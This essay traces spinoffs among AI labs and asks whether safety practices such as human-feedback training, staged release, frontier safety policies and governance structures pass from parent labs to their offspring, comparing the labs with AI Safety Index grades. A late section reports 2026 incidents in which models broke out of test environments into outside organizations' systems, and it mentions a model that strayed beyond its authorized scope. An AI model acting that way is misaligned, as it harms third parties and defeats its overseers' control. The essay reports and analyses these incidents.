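Many more AI researchers have since left to start companies. According to Singh (2026) in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, The Economist counted 29 new laboratories in two years, which together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of them had released a commercial product. *The rise of the neolab*, by Radical Ventures, a firm that invests in such companies, counts more than 40 over three years, with $40 billion between them. Both counts come to roughly 14 new laboratories a year.

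Neither is a count of spinoffs, which are companies started by people who left a firm in the same industry. Radical Ventures includes companies whose founders came from universities.

Drawing a family tree of AI laboratories requires knowing where their founders worked before. Keenable's *Two founder factories*, an automated survey of web pages, covers 15 laboratories founded between 2019 and 2025 and finds 22 links between them and five parent groups. That is an average of about 1.5 parents per laboratory, excluding any parents outside the five groups. The survey is useful for finding leads but not authoritative, and it lists eight co-founders for Anthropic without mentioning that the number is disputed.

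Two of the newer companies have founders who left Anthropic. Futurism reports that Andi Peng, a co-founder of Humans&, had come to disagree with Anthropic's emphasis on models that work alone for many hours, because she sees people and machines as complementary. The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* reports that Mirendil wants to use AI in fields such as biology and materials science. The table gives each founder's most recent employer in the industry, where the sources record one.

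| Company | Founders or founding team, and where they came from | Parents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Elon Musk (OpenAI's board until 2018), with engineers from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI | several | R&D World |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch (DeepMind); Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix (Meta) | two | Keenable |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI) | one | Singh |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati and Barret Zoph (OpenAI) | one | Keenable |
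| Humans& | Andi Peng (Anthropic); Eric Zelikman and Yuchen He (xAI) | two | Futurism |
| Mirendil | Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta (Anthropic); Shayan Salehian (xAI); Tara Rezaei (intern at OpenAI) | two, or three with the internship | The Decoder |

Four of the six have more than one parent. Among Phillips's law firms, those with multiple parents failed more often. The table probably understates how common multiple parents are, because it covers only the founders whose previous jobs the sources mention, and only the last of those jobs. Neyshabur, for example, had spent more than five years at Google DeepMind before he joined Anthropic.

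People also move between these companies without founding anything. Schulman, one of OpenAI's original eleven, joined Anthropic in August 2024 and left for Thinking Machines six months later. Kingma, another of the eleven, went from OpenAI to Google Brain and later to Anthropic. Either man could have brought a practice from OpenAI to Anthropic years after the split, and it would look like one Anthropic's founders had brought.

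By the definition used here, OpenAI is the parent of Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. Anthropic and xAI are both parents of Mirendil and Humans&. xAI is itself a spinoff only if some of the engineers Musk recruited count as founders, because Musk had been OpenAI's co-chair and a donor, not a member of its staff, and had left the board five years before he started xAI. DeepMind's clear spinoff in the table is Mistral, not OpenAI.

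## Which safety practices passed from lab to lab?

Most of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. By then OpenAI was already training models from human feedback, studying scaling laws and interpretability, and releasing new models cautiously, so they could have learned these practices there. They could not have taken frontier safety policies, the published rules that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, from OpenAI because no major AI company had one until 2023.

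### Training from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Somebody has to write the rule that sets the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A rule simple enough to write down often rewards behaviour that nobody wanted.

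They had the program learn the rule from people. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to predict these choices. The program trains on the predicted rewards while more comparisons come in. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips, the predicted probability that the person will prefer the first is

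exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the probability is 73%. The gap between two chess players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the predictor until its probabilities fit the choices people made.

Contractors took three to five seconds to make each comparison. The program learned most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks in the study from five hours of their time or less. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, even though it was unclear how to write a rule for that task.

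Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind. The remaining author, Tom Brown, gave a personal email address. The two labs share this method because their staff developed it together. Christiano and colleagues followed the basic approach of academic papers from 2012 and 2014 by the computer scientist Riad Akrour and others, and described their main contribution as making it work on much harder tasks.

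Both labs kept using the method. At DeepMind, Leike and others built a research programme around it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). At OpenAI, Amodei and Christiano helped apply it to summarizing text in 2020. In April 2022, Anthropic described its own assistant trained with the method. Later that year it introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model does much of the comparing itself by consulting a written list of principles. Anthropic wrote in its strategy essay *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that Constitutional AI would have been impossible without the earlier work on human feedback.

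It is unusually clear how training with human feedback reached Anthropic, because Amodei and Brown had helped develop the method before they founded the company. Anthropic still inherited the method, even though they were its inventors as much as its learners. Using it is weak evidence that either company is cautious. Human feedback makes a model more pleasant to use as well as less likely to cause harm, so a company with no interest in safety would want it too, and most large developers now train their chatbots this way. People in the AI safety community still argue about whether developing the method was safety research. Anthropic believes it was, partly because later safety methods depend on it.

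### Scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and nine colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Kaplan and his colleagues found that the loss falls smoothly as the model, its training data and the computing power behind it grow. For a model with N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and plenty of data,

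loss = (c / N)^0.076

where c is a constant. A model with ten times as many parameters has a loss about 16% lower, because 10^−0.076 is roughly 0.84. Improvement on these terms is expensive, but a lab can estimate it before paying for it.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" had ten authors, four of whom (Kaplan, Brown, Amodei and Sam McCandlish) later co-founded Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the team behind the scaling laws also led the training of GPT-3, which had about 175 billion parameters. Few people had trained a model that large, and several who had done so left OpenAI together, which should have made the skill easier to carry over.

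The belief behind the work may be older than the founders' time at OpenAI. Anthropic says some of its people noticed in the mid-2010s that larger systems were consistently smarter. In a 2015 paper on speech recognition, Amodei and his colleagues at Baidu found that errors fell by about 40% for each tenfold increase in training data. If he already expected bigger systems to work better when he arrived at OpenAI in 2016, he gained the money and colleagues to test the idea on language there, rather than the idea itself.

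DeepMind copied OpenAI's approach of scaling up language models, with help from a recruit who knew the reasoning behind it. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao writes that Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, joined DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo he had brought with him on why to scale up the models. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into them.

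### The dispute over scaling

Critics of Anthropic argue that its founders took OpenAI's habit of scaling with them, along with their worries about it. Hao's account supports at least the claim about scaling. After GPT-2, Amodei argued that OpenAI should build a much larger model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, using the lead to make it safe. He wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when a few dozen chips still counted as large-scale. Some colleagues preferred to scale up in smaller steps.

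Anthropic's future founders had won the argument on this question at OpenAI, and they continued the policy at Anthropic. In an online discussion of the company's essay *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one reader complained that two supposedly safety-minded organizations were speeding up AI by racing each other, but acknowledged that large models are very expensive to train and that the money has to come from somewhere.

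In its published reply, Anthropic argues that safety research needs frontier models, the most capable ones of their time. The company says that large models differ in kind from small ones, that some of the differences appear suddenly, and that the most serious dangers may arise only in systems close to human ability. It adds that some safety methods work only with capable models. One example is debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a judge. And if large models do prove very dangerous, the company expects that only experiments on them will produce convincing evidence.

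Anthropic admits that safety research involves a difficult trade-off, because it could bring dangerous technology into use sooner. It says this is why it generally does not publish work that makes models more capable. Several of its founders had published such work at OpenAI less than three years earlier, so the policy looks like a reaction to their own past practice as well as OpenAI's.

The reply is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to frontier models, but a weaker one for starting another company to build and sell them. Whether starting one was wise depends partly on how fast other companies would have moved anyway. Hao concludes that none of them would have spent such sums on scaling before ChatGPT's success, though this can't be tested. The possibility of sudden changes also makes a larger model both more useful to study and more dangerous to build. Anthropic itself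 warns that if the safety problem has no solution, the situation might look reassuring until very powerful systems exist.

### Interpretability

A neural network consists of many simple units that pass signals to one another. Training determines what each unit does, so even the network's builders don't know. One way to find out is feature visualization, which starts with an image of random noise and gradually changes it until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. If the result looks like dog fur, the unit probably detects dog fur. Chris Olah worked on such images at Google Brain from 2015.

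He continued this work at OpenAI, which he joined in 2018. In the 2020 essay *Zoom In*, he and his colleagues described circuits, groups of connected units that together do a recognizable job. In one image model, a unit detected cars by combining signals for windows in the upper part of the picture with signals for wheels in the lower part. At Anthropic, he and others applied the same approach to language models, starting with a paper in December 2021.

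Olah studied the insides of neural networks at Google Brain, OpenAI and then Anthropic, which is about as clear a channel between labs as one could find. He already had this interest when he arrived at OpenAI, so it reached Anthropic through sorting rather than OpenAI's influence. Anthropic did inherit the narrower idea of circuits from OpenAI, along with the team's experience of looking for them.

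Some later ideas travelled in the opposite direction, from Anthropic to other labs. A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things. In October 2023 Anthropic published a method for separating them, a month after a group of outside researchers published a similar one. OpenAI applied such a method to GPT-4 in June 2024. Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah at Anthropic, later led interpretability research at DeepMind.

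### Holding back a model

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others online or write spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and looked for signs of misuse in between, an approach that became known as staged release.

Seven people signed the announcement. Three of them (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director) later founded Anthropic. The other four, including Ilya Sutskever and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, stayed at OpenAI for years. Irene Solaiman was the first author of OpenAI's longer report on the release, followed by Brundage and Clark. So people on both sides of the later split shared the habit, and if it lasted, we would expect to find it at both companies.

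Delaying the full release of GPT-2 in 2019 didn't severely test anyone's principles, because OpenAI was not yet selling language models and lost little by waiting. Critics accused it of seeking publicity. Two graduate students published a replica of the full model in August, before OpenAI released the original. In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Computer security researchers already had a similar practice, often waiting to publish a flaw until somebody had fixed it.

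Anthropic later held back a model, which turned out to be a large sacrifice. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. ChatGPT came out that November. Anthropic began deploying Claude only after the gap between it and the best publicly available models had narrowed, although the reader who complained about racing thought Claude was still ahead when it came out.

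Anthropic's decision only loosely resembles OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, because OpenAI released smaller versions along the way and Anthropic kept the whole model back. It is closer to Amodei's proposal for GPT-3, to build quickly and release later. Given who was involved, Anthropic plausibly inherited the practice from OpenAI. But the evidence for its motive is the company's own account, and a firm barely a year old might also have been unready to serve the public.

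### Who published the first safety policy?

Anthropic, a spinoff of OpenAI, published a safety framework before its parent did. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024.

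When Anthropic announced its responsible scaling policy, it credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that had inspired it. ARC Evals, now called METR, is a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. It was then part of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) appeared a week after Anthropic's policy and explains the general idea. METR had been consulting several parties about such policies and credits Christiano with much of their content. In a statement for the British government's AI safety summit that autumn, Anthropic likewise said that the Alignment Research Center first suggested such policies.

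By March 2023, Anthropic planned to promise publicly not to develop models beyond a certain level of capability unless they could meet safety standards, according to an essay it published that month. It also planned to let an outside organization evaluate its models. It is unclear from the published record whether METR gave Anthropic the idea or helped it work out one it already had.

METR also had personal ties to these labs. Later in 2023, Christiano became one of the first trustees of a body that appoints Anthropic directors. METR also thanks Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei and once shared a house with Dario Amodei. The labs' shared practices came partly from a circle of OpenAI alumni and their friends.

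OpenAI's framework recognizes other organizations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and links to METR's post, but one passage is closer to Anthropic's text than to METR's. Anthropic distinguishes "deployment" risks, which arise from active use of a model, from "containment" risks, which arise from merely possessing it. OpenAI likewise pairs containment measures, for the risks of possession, with deployment mitigations, for the risks of active use. METR makes a similar distinction but does not pair these terms. Someone at OpenAI had probably read Anthropic's policy closely, unless both companies were working from an earlier draft by someone else.

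Google DeepMind cites METR, Anthropic and OpenAI in a footnote and thanks METR for its expertise. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes the company as following "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's name for such policies. The third version of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, still cites all three organizations.

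DeepMind had also contributed to the ideas the labs shared. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane of DeepMind published a paper on testing models for extreme risks, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities. The labs therefore drew the general idea from a common source, and much of its spread came from copying. Anthropic openly encouraged the copying, saying in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, that it published its policy partly because it wanted every frontier developer to adopt one.

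### What the first versions required

All three companies tied their tests to "effective compute", the computing power that goes into a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Safety levels modelled on those for dangerous microbes. Level 3 means a substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs that a model can copy itself unaided | Low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomy | Seven "Critical Capability Levels" across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research |
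| When to test | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | As often as needed, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Aims for every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning |
| Safeguards | Protection against theft before training a level 3 model. Before release, experts must try and fail to misuse it | No release if risk is above medium after safeguards, and no further development if it is above high | Five security levels and four deployment levels, not yet matched to the thresholds |
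| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay release | Stop until safeguards lower the risk | Put work on hold, or add measures such as more precise tests |
| Who decides | The board approves changes to the policy, and a designated officer reports on compliance every quarter | The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision | Not specified |

The commentary *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* points out that OpenAI and DeepMind judged one capability at a time, while Anthropic's levels were broader. A model that was dangerous only in biology would need all of Anthropic's level 3 safeguards, whereas OpenAI could tailor its safeguards to the area where the model scored high. Only OpenAI had a threshold for persuasion, and DeepMind left the risk that models might turn against people to a later version of its framework.

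Anthropic and DeepMind tested at similar intervals but left different margins for error. Suppose Anthropic's test raises an alarm once a model's effective compute reaches 100 units. Anthropic wanted the alarm to come at a sixth of the dangerous level, so that level would be 600. Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase, so a model that just escaped the alarm would be tested again at about 400, still well below the dangerous level. DeepMind also planned for a sixfold buffer but tested only at every sixfold increase, so the same model's next test would come at about 600. Both companies also tested at least every three months, which would help if training was slow.

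The companies differed most on who makes safety decisions. OpenAI created an internal Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders appointed its members and could act without consulting them. OpenAI published these rules a month after its board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leaders still approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Anthropic gave its board a say over changes to its own rules and promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

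METR thought a good policy should cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The first version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was least detailed on accountability, since it did not specify who would order a halt or how outsiders could tell whether one had happened. A critic compared it with the other two policies in a post called *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. DeepMind described the framework as exploratory and planned to implement it by early 2025.

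METR and Anthropic also both included an escape clause. METR suggested that a developer might continue despite the danger if rivals were scaling recklessly and it had exhausted other ways of stopping them, provided it openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. OpenAI added a provision about less careful rivals in 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its own policy in 2026. A shared exception is at least as good evidence as a shared headline promise that one organization read another's policy, because a company has less reason to arrive at the same exception independently.

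### Who controls the company?

DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of selling to Google in 2014. Google never published a list of its members. The board appears to have been the safety council that Elon Musk gave up on after one meeting. The founders then negotiated for years to give DeepMind more legal independence, but they had little to bargain with except their own departure, because they had already sold the company. One of their ideas was a structure like a non-profit's, so that no single corporation would control very powerful AI. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks.

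OpenAI's original non-profit form addresses part of this problem, since a non-profit has no owner to overrule it. If Musk's testimony is accurate, this choice was deliberate. But it can't have been a response to the failed talks, which ended more than five years after OpenAI began.

OpenAI had chosen to be a non-profit, which made it hard to raise the money that large models required. In 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. The company's first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. This solved the funding problem and gave investors a stake in OpenAI's decisions.

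In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusual promise that if another safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI left the details to be agreed case by case. It has never announced that it was invoking the promise. Anthropic's founders worked under this charter for more than two years but did not copy the clause into Anthropic's rules, which is a small piece of evidence that spinoffs don't inherit their parent's practices wholesale.

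In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, Microsoft had offered them jobs, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal authority to remove him but not enough support from staff and investors to keep him out. In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap on profits and turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the directors.

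Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Directors of such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, although in practice only shareholders can sue them for failing to. The form resembles the mixture of public good and market that Amodei recommended in his last weeks at OpenAI, but start-ups with a social mission often choose it, so the choice is weak evidence of where the founders got the idea.

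Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in September 2023, is more distinctive. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. Under Anthropic's first safety policy, the board had to consult the trust before changing the rules, and the officer in charge of compliance reported to both. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

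Anthropic announced the trust two months before OpenAI's board failed, so the trust was not a response to that failure. It may have been a response to earlier experience, since Amodei had wanted to report directly to OpenAI's board and had watched a non-profit take on investors. The order of events is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. If employees sided with a chief executive whom the directors wanted to remove, the trust would face the same difficulty that defeated OpenAI's board.

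OpenAI also followed its spinoff Anthropic in adopting the public benefit form, more than four years later. In a May 2025 letter to employees, Altman called it the standard structure for other labs of this kind and named Anthropic and xAI as examples.

### Practices and explanations compared

| Practice | Channel | Best explanation | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback at DeepMind and OpenAI | Joint 2017 paper, building on academic work | Common source | Strong |
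| Human feedback at Anthropic | Dario Amodei and Brown | Inheritance | Strong for the method, weak as a sign of caution |
| Scaling at Anthropic | Four authors of the scaling laws paper | Inheritance of the method; the belief may be older | Strong for the method, moderate for the belief |
| Scaling of language models at DeepMind | Irving's move from OpenAI, and the example of GPT-3 | Copying | Moderate |
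| Interpretability at Anthropic | Olah and his colleagues | Sorting for the interest, inheritance for circuits | Strong |
| Holding back a new model | The Amodeis and Clark | Inheritance, with computer security as a possible common source | Moderate |
| Frontier safety policies | METR's advice and the published policies | Common source, then copying from offspring to parent | Strong for the order, moderate for who influenced whom |
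| OpenAI's non-profit form | Musk's dealings with DeepMind and Google | Reaction to a company that was not its parent | Moderate, since the main witness was suing OpenAI |
| Anthropic's trust | The founders' years at OpenAI | Reaction | Weak |
| OpenAI's move to a public benefit corporation | The example of Anthropic and others | Copying from offspring to parent, among other reasons | Moderate |

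## Does descent predict a lab's safety conduct, and does it last?

Anthropic, xAI and Mistral each had founders from DeepMind or OpenAI. If descent shaped a lab's safety practices, these three should resemble DeepMind and OpenAI more closely than other AI companies do. In the best-known comparison of developers' safety practices, Anthropic ranks first of nine companies, xAI seventh and Mistral last.

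### How the AI Safety Index works

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The July 2026 edition was the fourth, and the institute still presented it as current at the start of December.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test a model before release. They drew on company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from F (0) to A+ (4.3), each covering the domains they knew best out of six. The experts chose how much each indicator should count. Each domain score is the average of the experts' grades, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

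This method suits written policies better than culture. The institute can't verify what companies tell it, and it acknowledges that the index may undervalue safety culture because culture is hard to measure. One indicator measures whether employees feel able to report safety concerns. It is one of four indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights it would make up about 4% of the overall score.

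Companies score higher on some indicators for cooperating with the institute. One indicator is whether a company answered the questionnaire, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organized, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Five companies answered the questionnaire, and all five rank above the four that didn't. If answering were unrelated to rank, this would happen once in 126 times. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, or an answer may give reviewers more to credit.

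Mistral, one of the four, objected that the framework doesn't suit how it develops its models, which users can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions buyers that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, rates only labs' published safety frameworks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The institute also ranks Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but the two ratings aren't fully independent, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six domains.

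### Grades beside founders' origins

The table lists the July 2026 grades alongside where the founders came from. Z.ai, founded by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, represents the three Chinese developers in the index.

| Company | Where the founders came from | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B |
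| OpenAI | Google, Stripe, Y Combinator, universities | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | University College London, among others | 2.01 | C | C | C- |
| Meta | Laboratory inside a social media company | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Tsinghua University | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | DeepMind, OpenAI, Google and others | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | DeepMind and Meta | 0.33 | F | F | F |

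OpenAI's score is just short of the 2.3 that a C+ is worth, and one passage of the index does call it a C+.

Anthropic's safety conduct is close to that of its parent, OpenAI, but descent may not be the reason. DeepMind's conduct is nearly as close to OpenAI's, and OpenAI does not descend from DeepMind. The three labs have also had years to copy each other's policies and hire each other's staff.

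The other two offspring, xAI and Mistral, don't fit the pattern. Among the seven companies other than the two parents, DeepMind and OpenAI, Anthropic ranks first, xAI fifth and Mistral seventh. Their average rank is 4.3, against the 4.0 we would expect if descent made no difference. Their average score is 1.21, compared with 0.89 for the four companies that don't descend from either parent, which include Alibaba Cloud (0.87) and DeepSeek (0.47). Without Anthropic, the offspring's average would be 0.49.

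Seven companies are too few to show much, whatever their grades. Even if the three offspring had taken the top three places, chance alone would produce that result about 3% of the time, since there are 35 ways to choose three of seven. The grades are enough to refute the claim that founders from DeepMind or OpenAI guarantee a well-rated company, but not to rule out a moderate tendency in either direction.

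The parent labs also differ too little to show whether descent matters. Phillips could detect an effect of parentage among law firms only because some parent firms had promoted women and others hadn't. DeepMind and OpenAI received the same letter grade. Their 2026 grades are also a poor guide to what Anthropic's founders experienced at OpenAI before 2021, or what Arthur Mensch experienced at DeepMind before he started Mistral in 2023.

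### xAI

Judging by its founders' backgrounds, xAI had a good chance of inheriting some caution. In March 2023, Elon Musk joined researchers and industry leaders in calling on developers to pause training powerful models. When he presented xAI that July, its website listed twelve founders, including him, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind (Fortune, 2023).

At least four of the other eleven had worked at DeepMind or OpenAI. A staff chart in Fortune (November 2023) lists Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at both, and Manuel Kroiss and Toby Pohlen, who had worked at DeepMind. Kyle Kosic came from OpenAI and returned there in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Counting Musk, who had co-chaired OpenAI, the total is at least five of the twelve. Most of the rest came from Google, Microsoft, Tesla or the University of Toronto.

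xAI ranked fourth of eight companies in the previous edition of the index, with a D (Fortune, 2025). It has since fallen to seventh of nine, with an F. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI had published a safety framework with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Reviewers also criticized xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs.

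Part of the fall may come from missing information, because for the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer the questionnaire. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports on a lawsuit that came too late to affect the grade. In it, a former engineer who now runs an AI safety think tank alleges that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns.

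xAI's grade also fell as its founders left. Half of the original twelve had gone by February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). By late March Musk was the only one left, as Mint's *Elon Musk's xAI has lost all 8 of its original co-founders* reports (the title counts only those who had left since the start of January). If the founders had brought cautious habits from DeepMind and OpenAI, we would expect those habits to fade at this point. But SpaceX took over xAI in February, Musk reorganized it that month, and dozens of employees then left, any of which could have affected its practices. And xAI had only a D in December 2025, when nine of the twelve founders were still there.

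The founders' previous jobs may matter more. Fortune's chart lists Babuschkin, Szegedy, Wu and Pohlen as technical staff or research scientists, and the reports mention no one who had run a safety team. Anthropic's founders included OpenAI's head of safety and policy (Daniela Amodei), its former policy director (Jack Clark) and the leader of its interpretability work (Chris Olah). An engineer who spent six years at DeepMind may have learned a lot about training models but almost nothing about who decides to delay one. If so, xAI's founders came from the right labs but didn't know enough about those labs' safety practices to bring them to xAI.

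That explanation would be more convincing if somebody had offered it in 2023. Once the grades are known, anyone can excuse a badly rated spinoff by saying it had the wrong founders. A fair test would first classify founders by their work at the parent, and only then examine how their companies behaved.

Z.ai's rating suggests that where a company operates can affect its grade more than where its founders previously worked. It has no published safety framework and no founders from an American lab, yet it scores above xAI and Mistral. The reviewers attribute its rating largely to Chinese regulation.

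### Policies and conduct

Companies can easily copy each other's documents, so conduct should be better evidence of descent. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Reviewers thought OpenAI's record did not match its policy, and said the same of DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. They cited the alleged firing of an employee, Ryan Beiermeister, at OpenAI; complaints of retaliation and employees' opposition to military contracts at DeepMind; and the enforcement of an agreement that forbade criticism of the company at Meta. They did not include Anthropic, and its governance grade is a full letter above its parent's. Founders who had spent years in conflict with their managers might take more care over how employees can object, but no evidence connects the two.

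Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Such a sacrifice makes a stated value believable. But when journalists asked Dario Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used it, but maintained that the use stayed within Anthropic's limits because a person had made the final decision.

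In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a small number of trusted organizations because of what it could do in cyberattacks. OpenAI made a comparable decision in the autumn, when it gave up a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). By then both companies faced governments, lawsuits, and business customers who would blame them for an accident, so the similarity may not come from a shared habit, even though people from both sides of the 2020 split had worked on the cautious release of GPT-2.

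### When models left their tests

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all entered outside organizations' systems during tests that the companies had meant to confine to closed environments. Failures at all four companies suggest that the cause was not specific to one family of labs. The institute stopped collecting evidence in June, so the grades do not cover the summer's incidents.

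In OpenAI's best-known incident, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 20 July. OpenAI announced its agents' role the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. On 26 August OpenAI and two non-profits that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the incident.

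Anthropic's disclosure followed on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had gained access to three organizations' systems during tests that staff had set up incorrectly, with the earliest incident in April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
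|---|---|---|
| When the incidents happened | 11–13 July | From April |
| First public disclosure | By the victim, 16 July | By Anthropic, 30 July |
| Company's own disclosure | 21 July | 30 July |
| Response | Paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks |

OpenAI disclosed the intrusion about a week after it happened, and Anthropic disclosed its earliest one after about three months. This does not show that OpenAI was more open, because a victim had already gone public before OpenAI did, and Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. Anthropic's delay is worrying whether its staff knew in April and the company kept quiet, or they learned of the intrusion only in July, after its monitoring had missed it for months.

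OpenAI and Anthropic responded in much the same way. Each stopped some profitable work within weeks and published an account. Inheritance could explain the similarity, but so could press attention, advice from the same outside experts, or Anthropic's managers watching what OpenAI did. Meta, which has no comparable descent from either company, also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). These responses therefore don't clearly separate Anthropic and OpenAI from the rest of the industry.

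### Leike and the culture at OpenAI

OpenAI lost some of its most safety-minded managers when Anthropic's founders left. Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. The team worked on how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Leike wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

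Leike knew the company well, and his complaint concerned something specific that managers control. But he had also just lost a dispute over resources. He joined OpenAI in early 2021, after most of Anthropic's founders had gone, so he could not compare the company before and after they left. His statement fits the idea that losing a cautious faction lets a parent company become less cautious. It fits equally well with the idea that ChatGPT's success made OpenAI less cautious, by giving it products to rush and a much larger staff, most of whom had never worked with the people who left.

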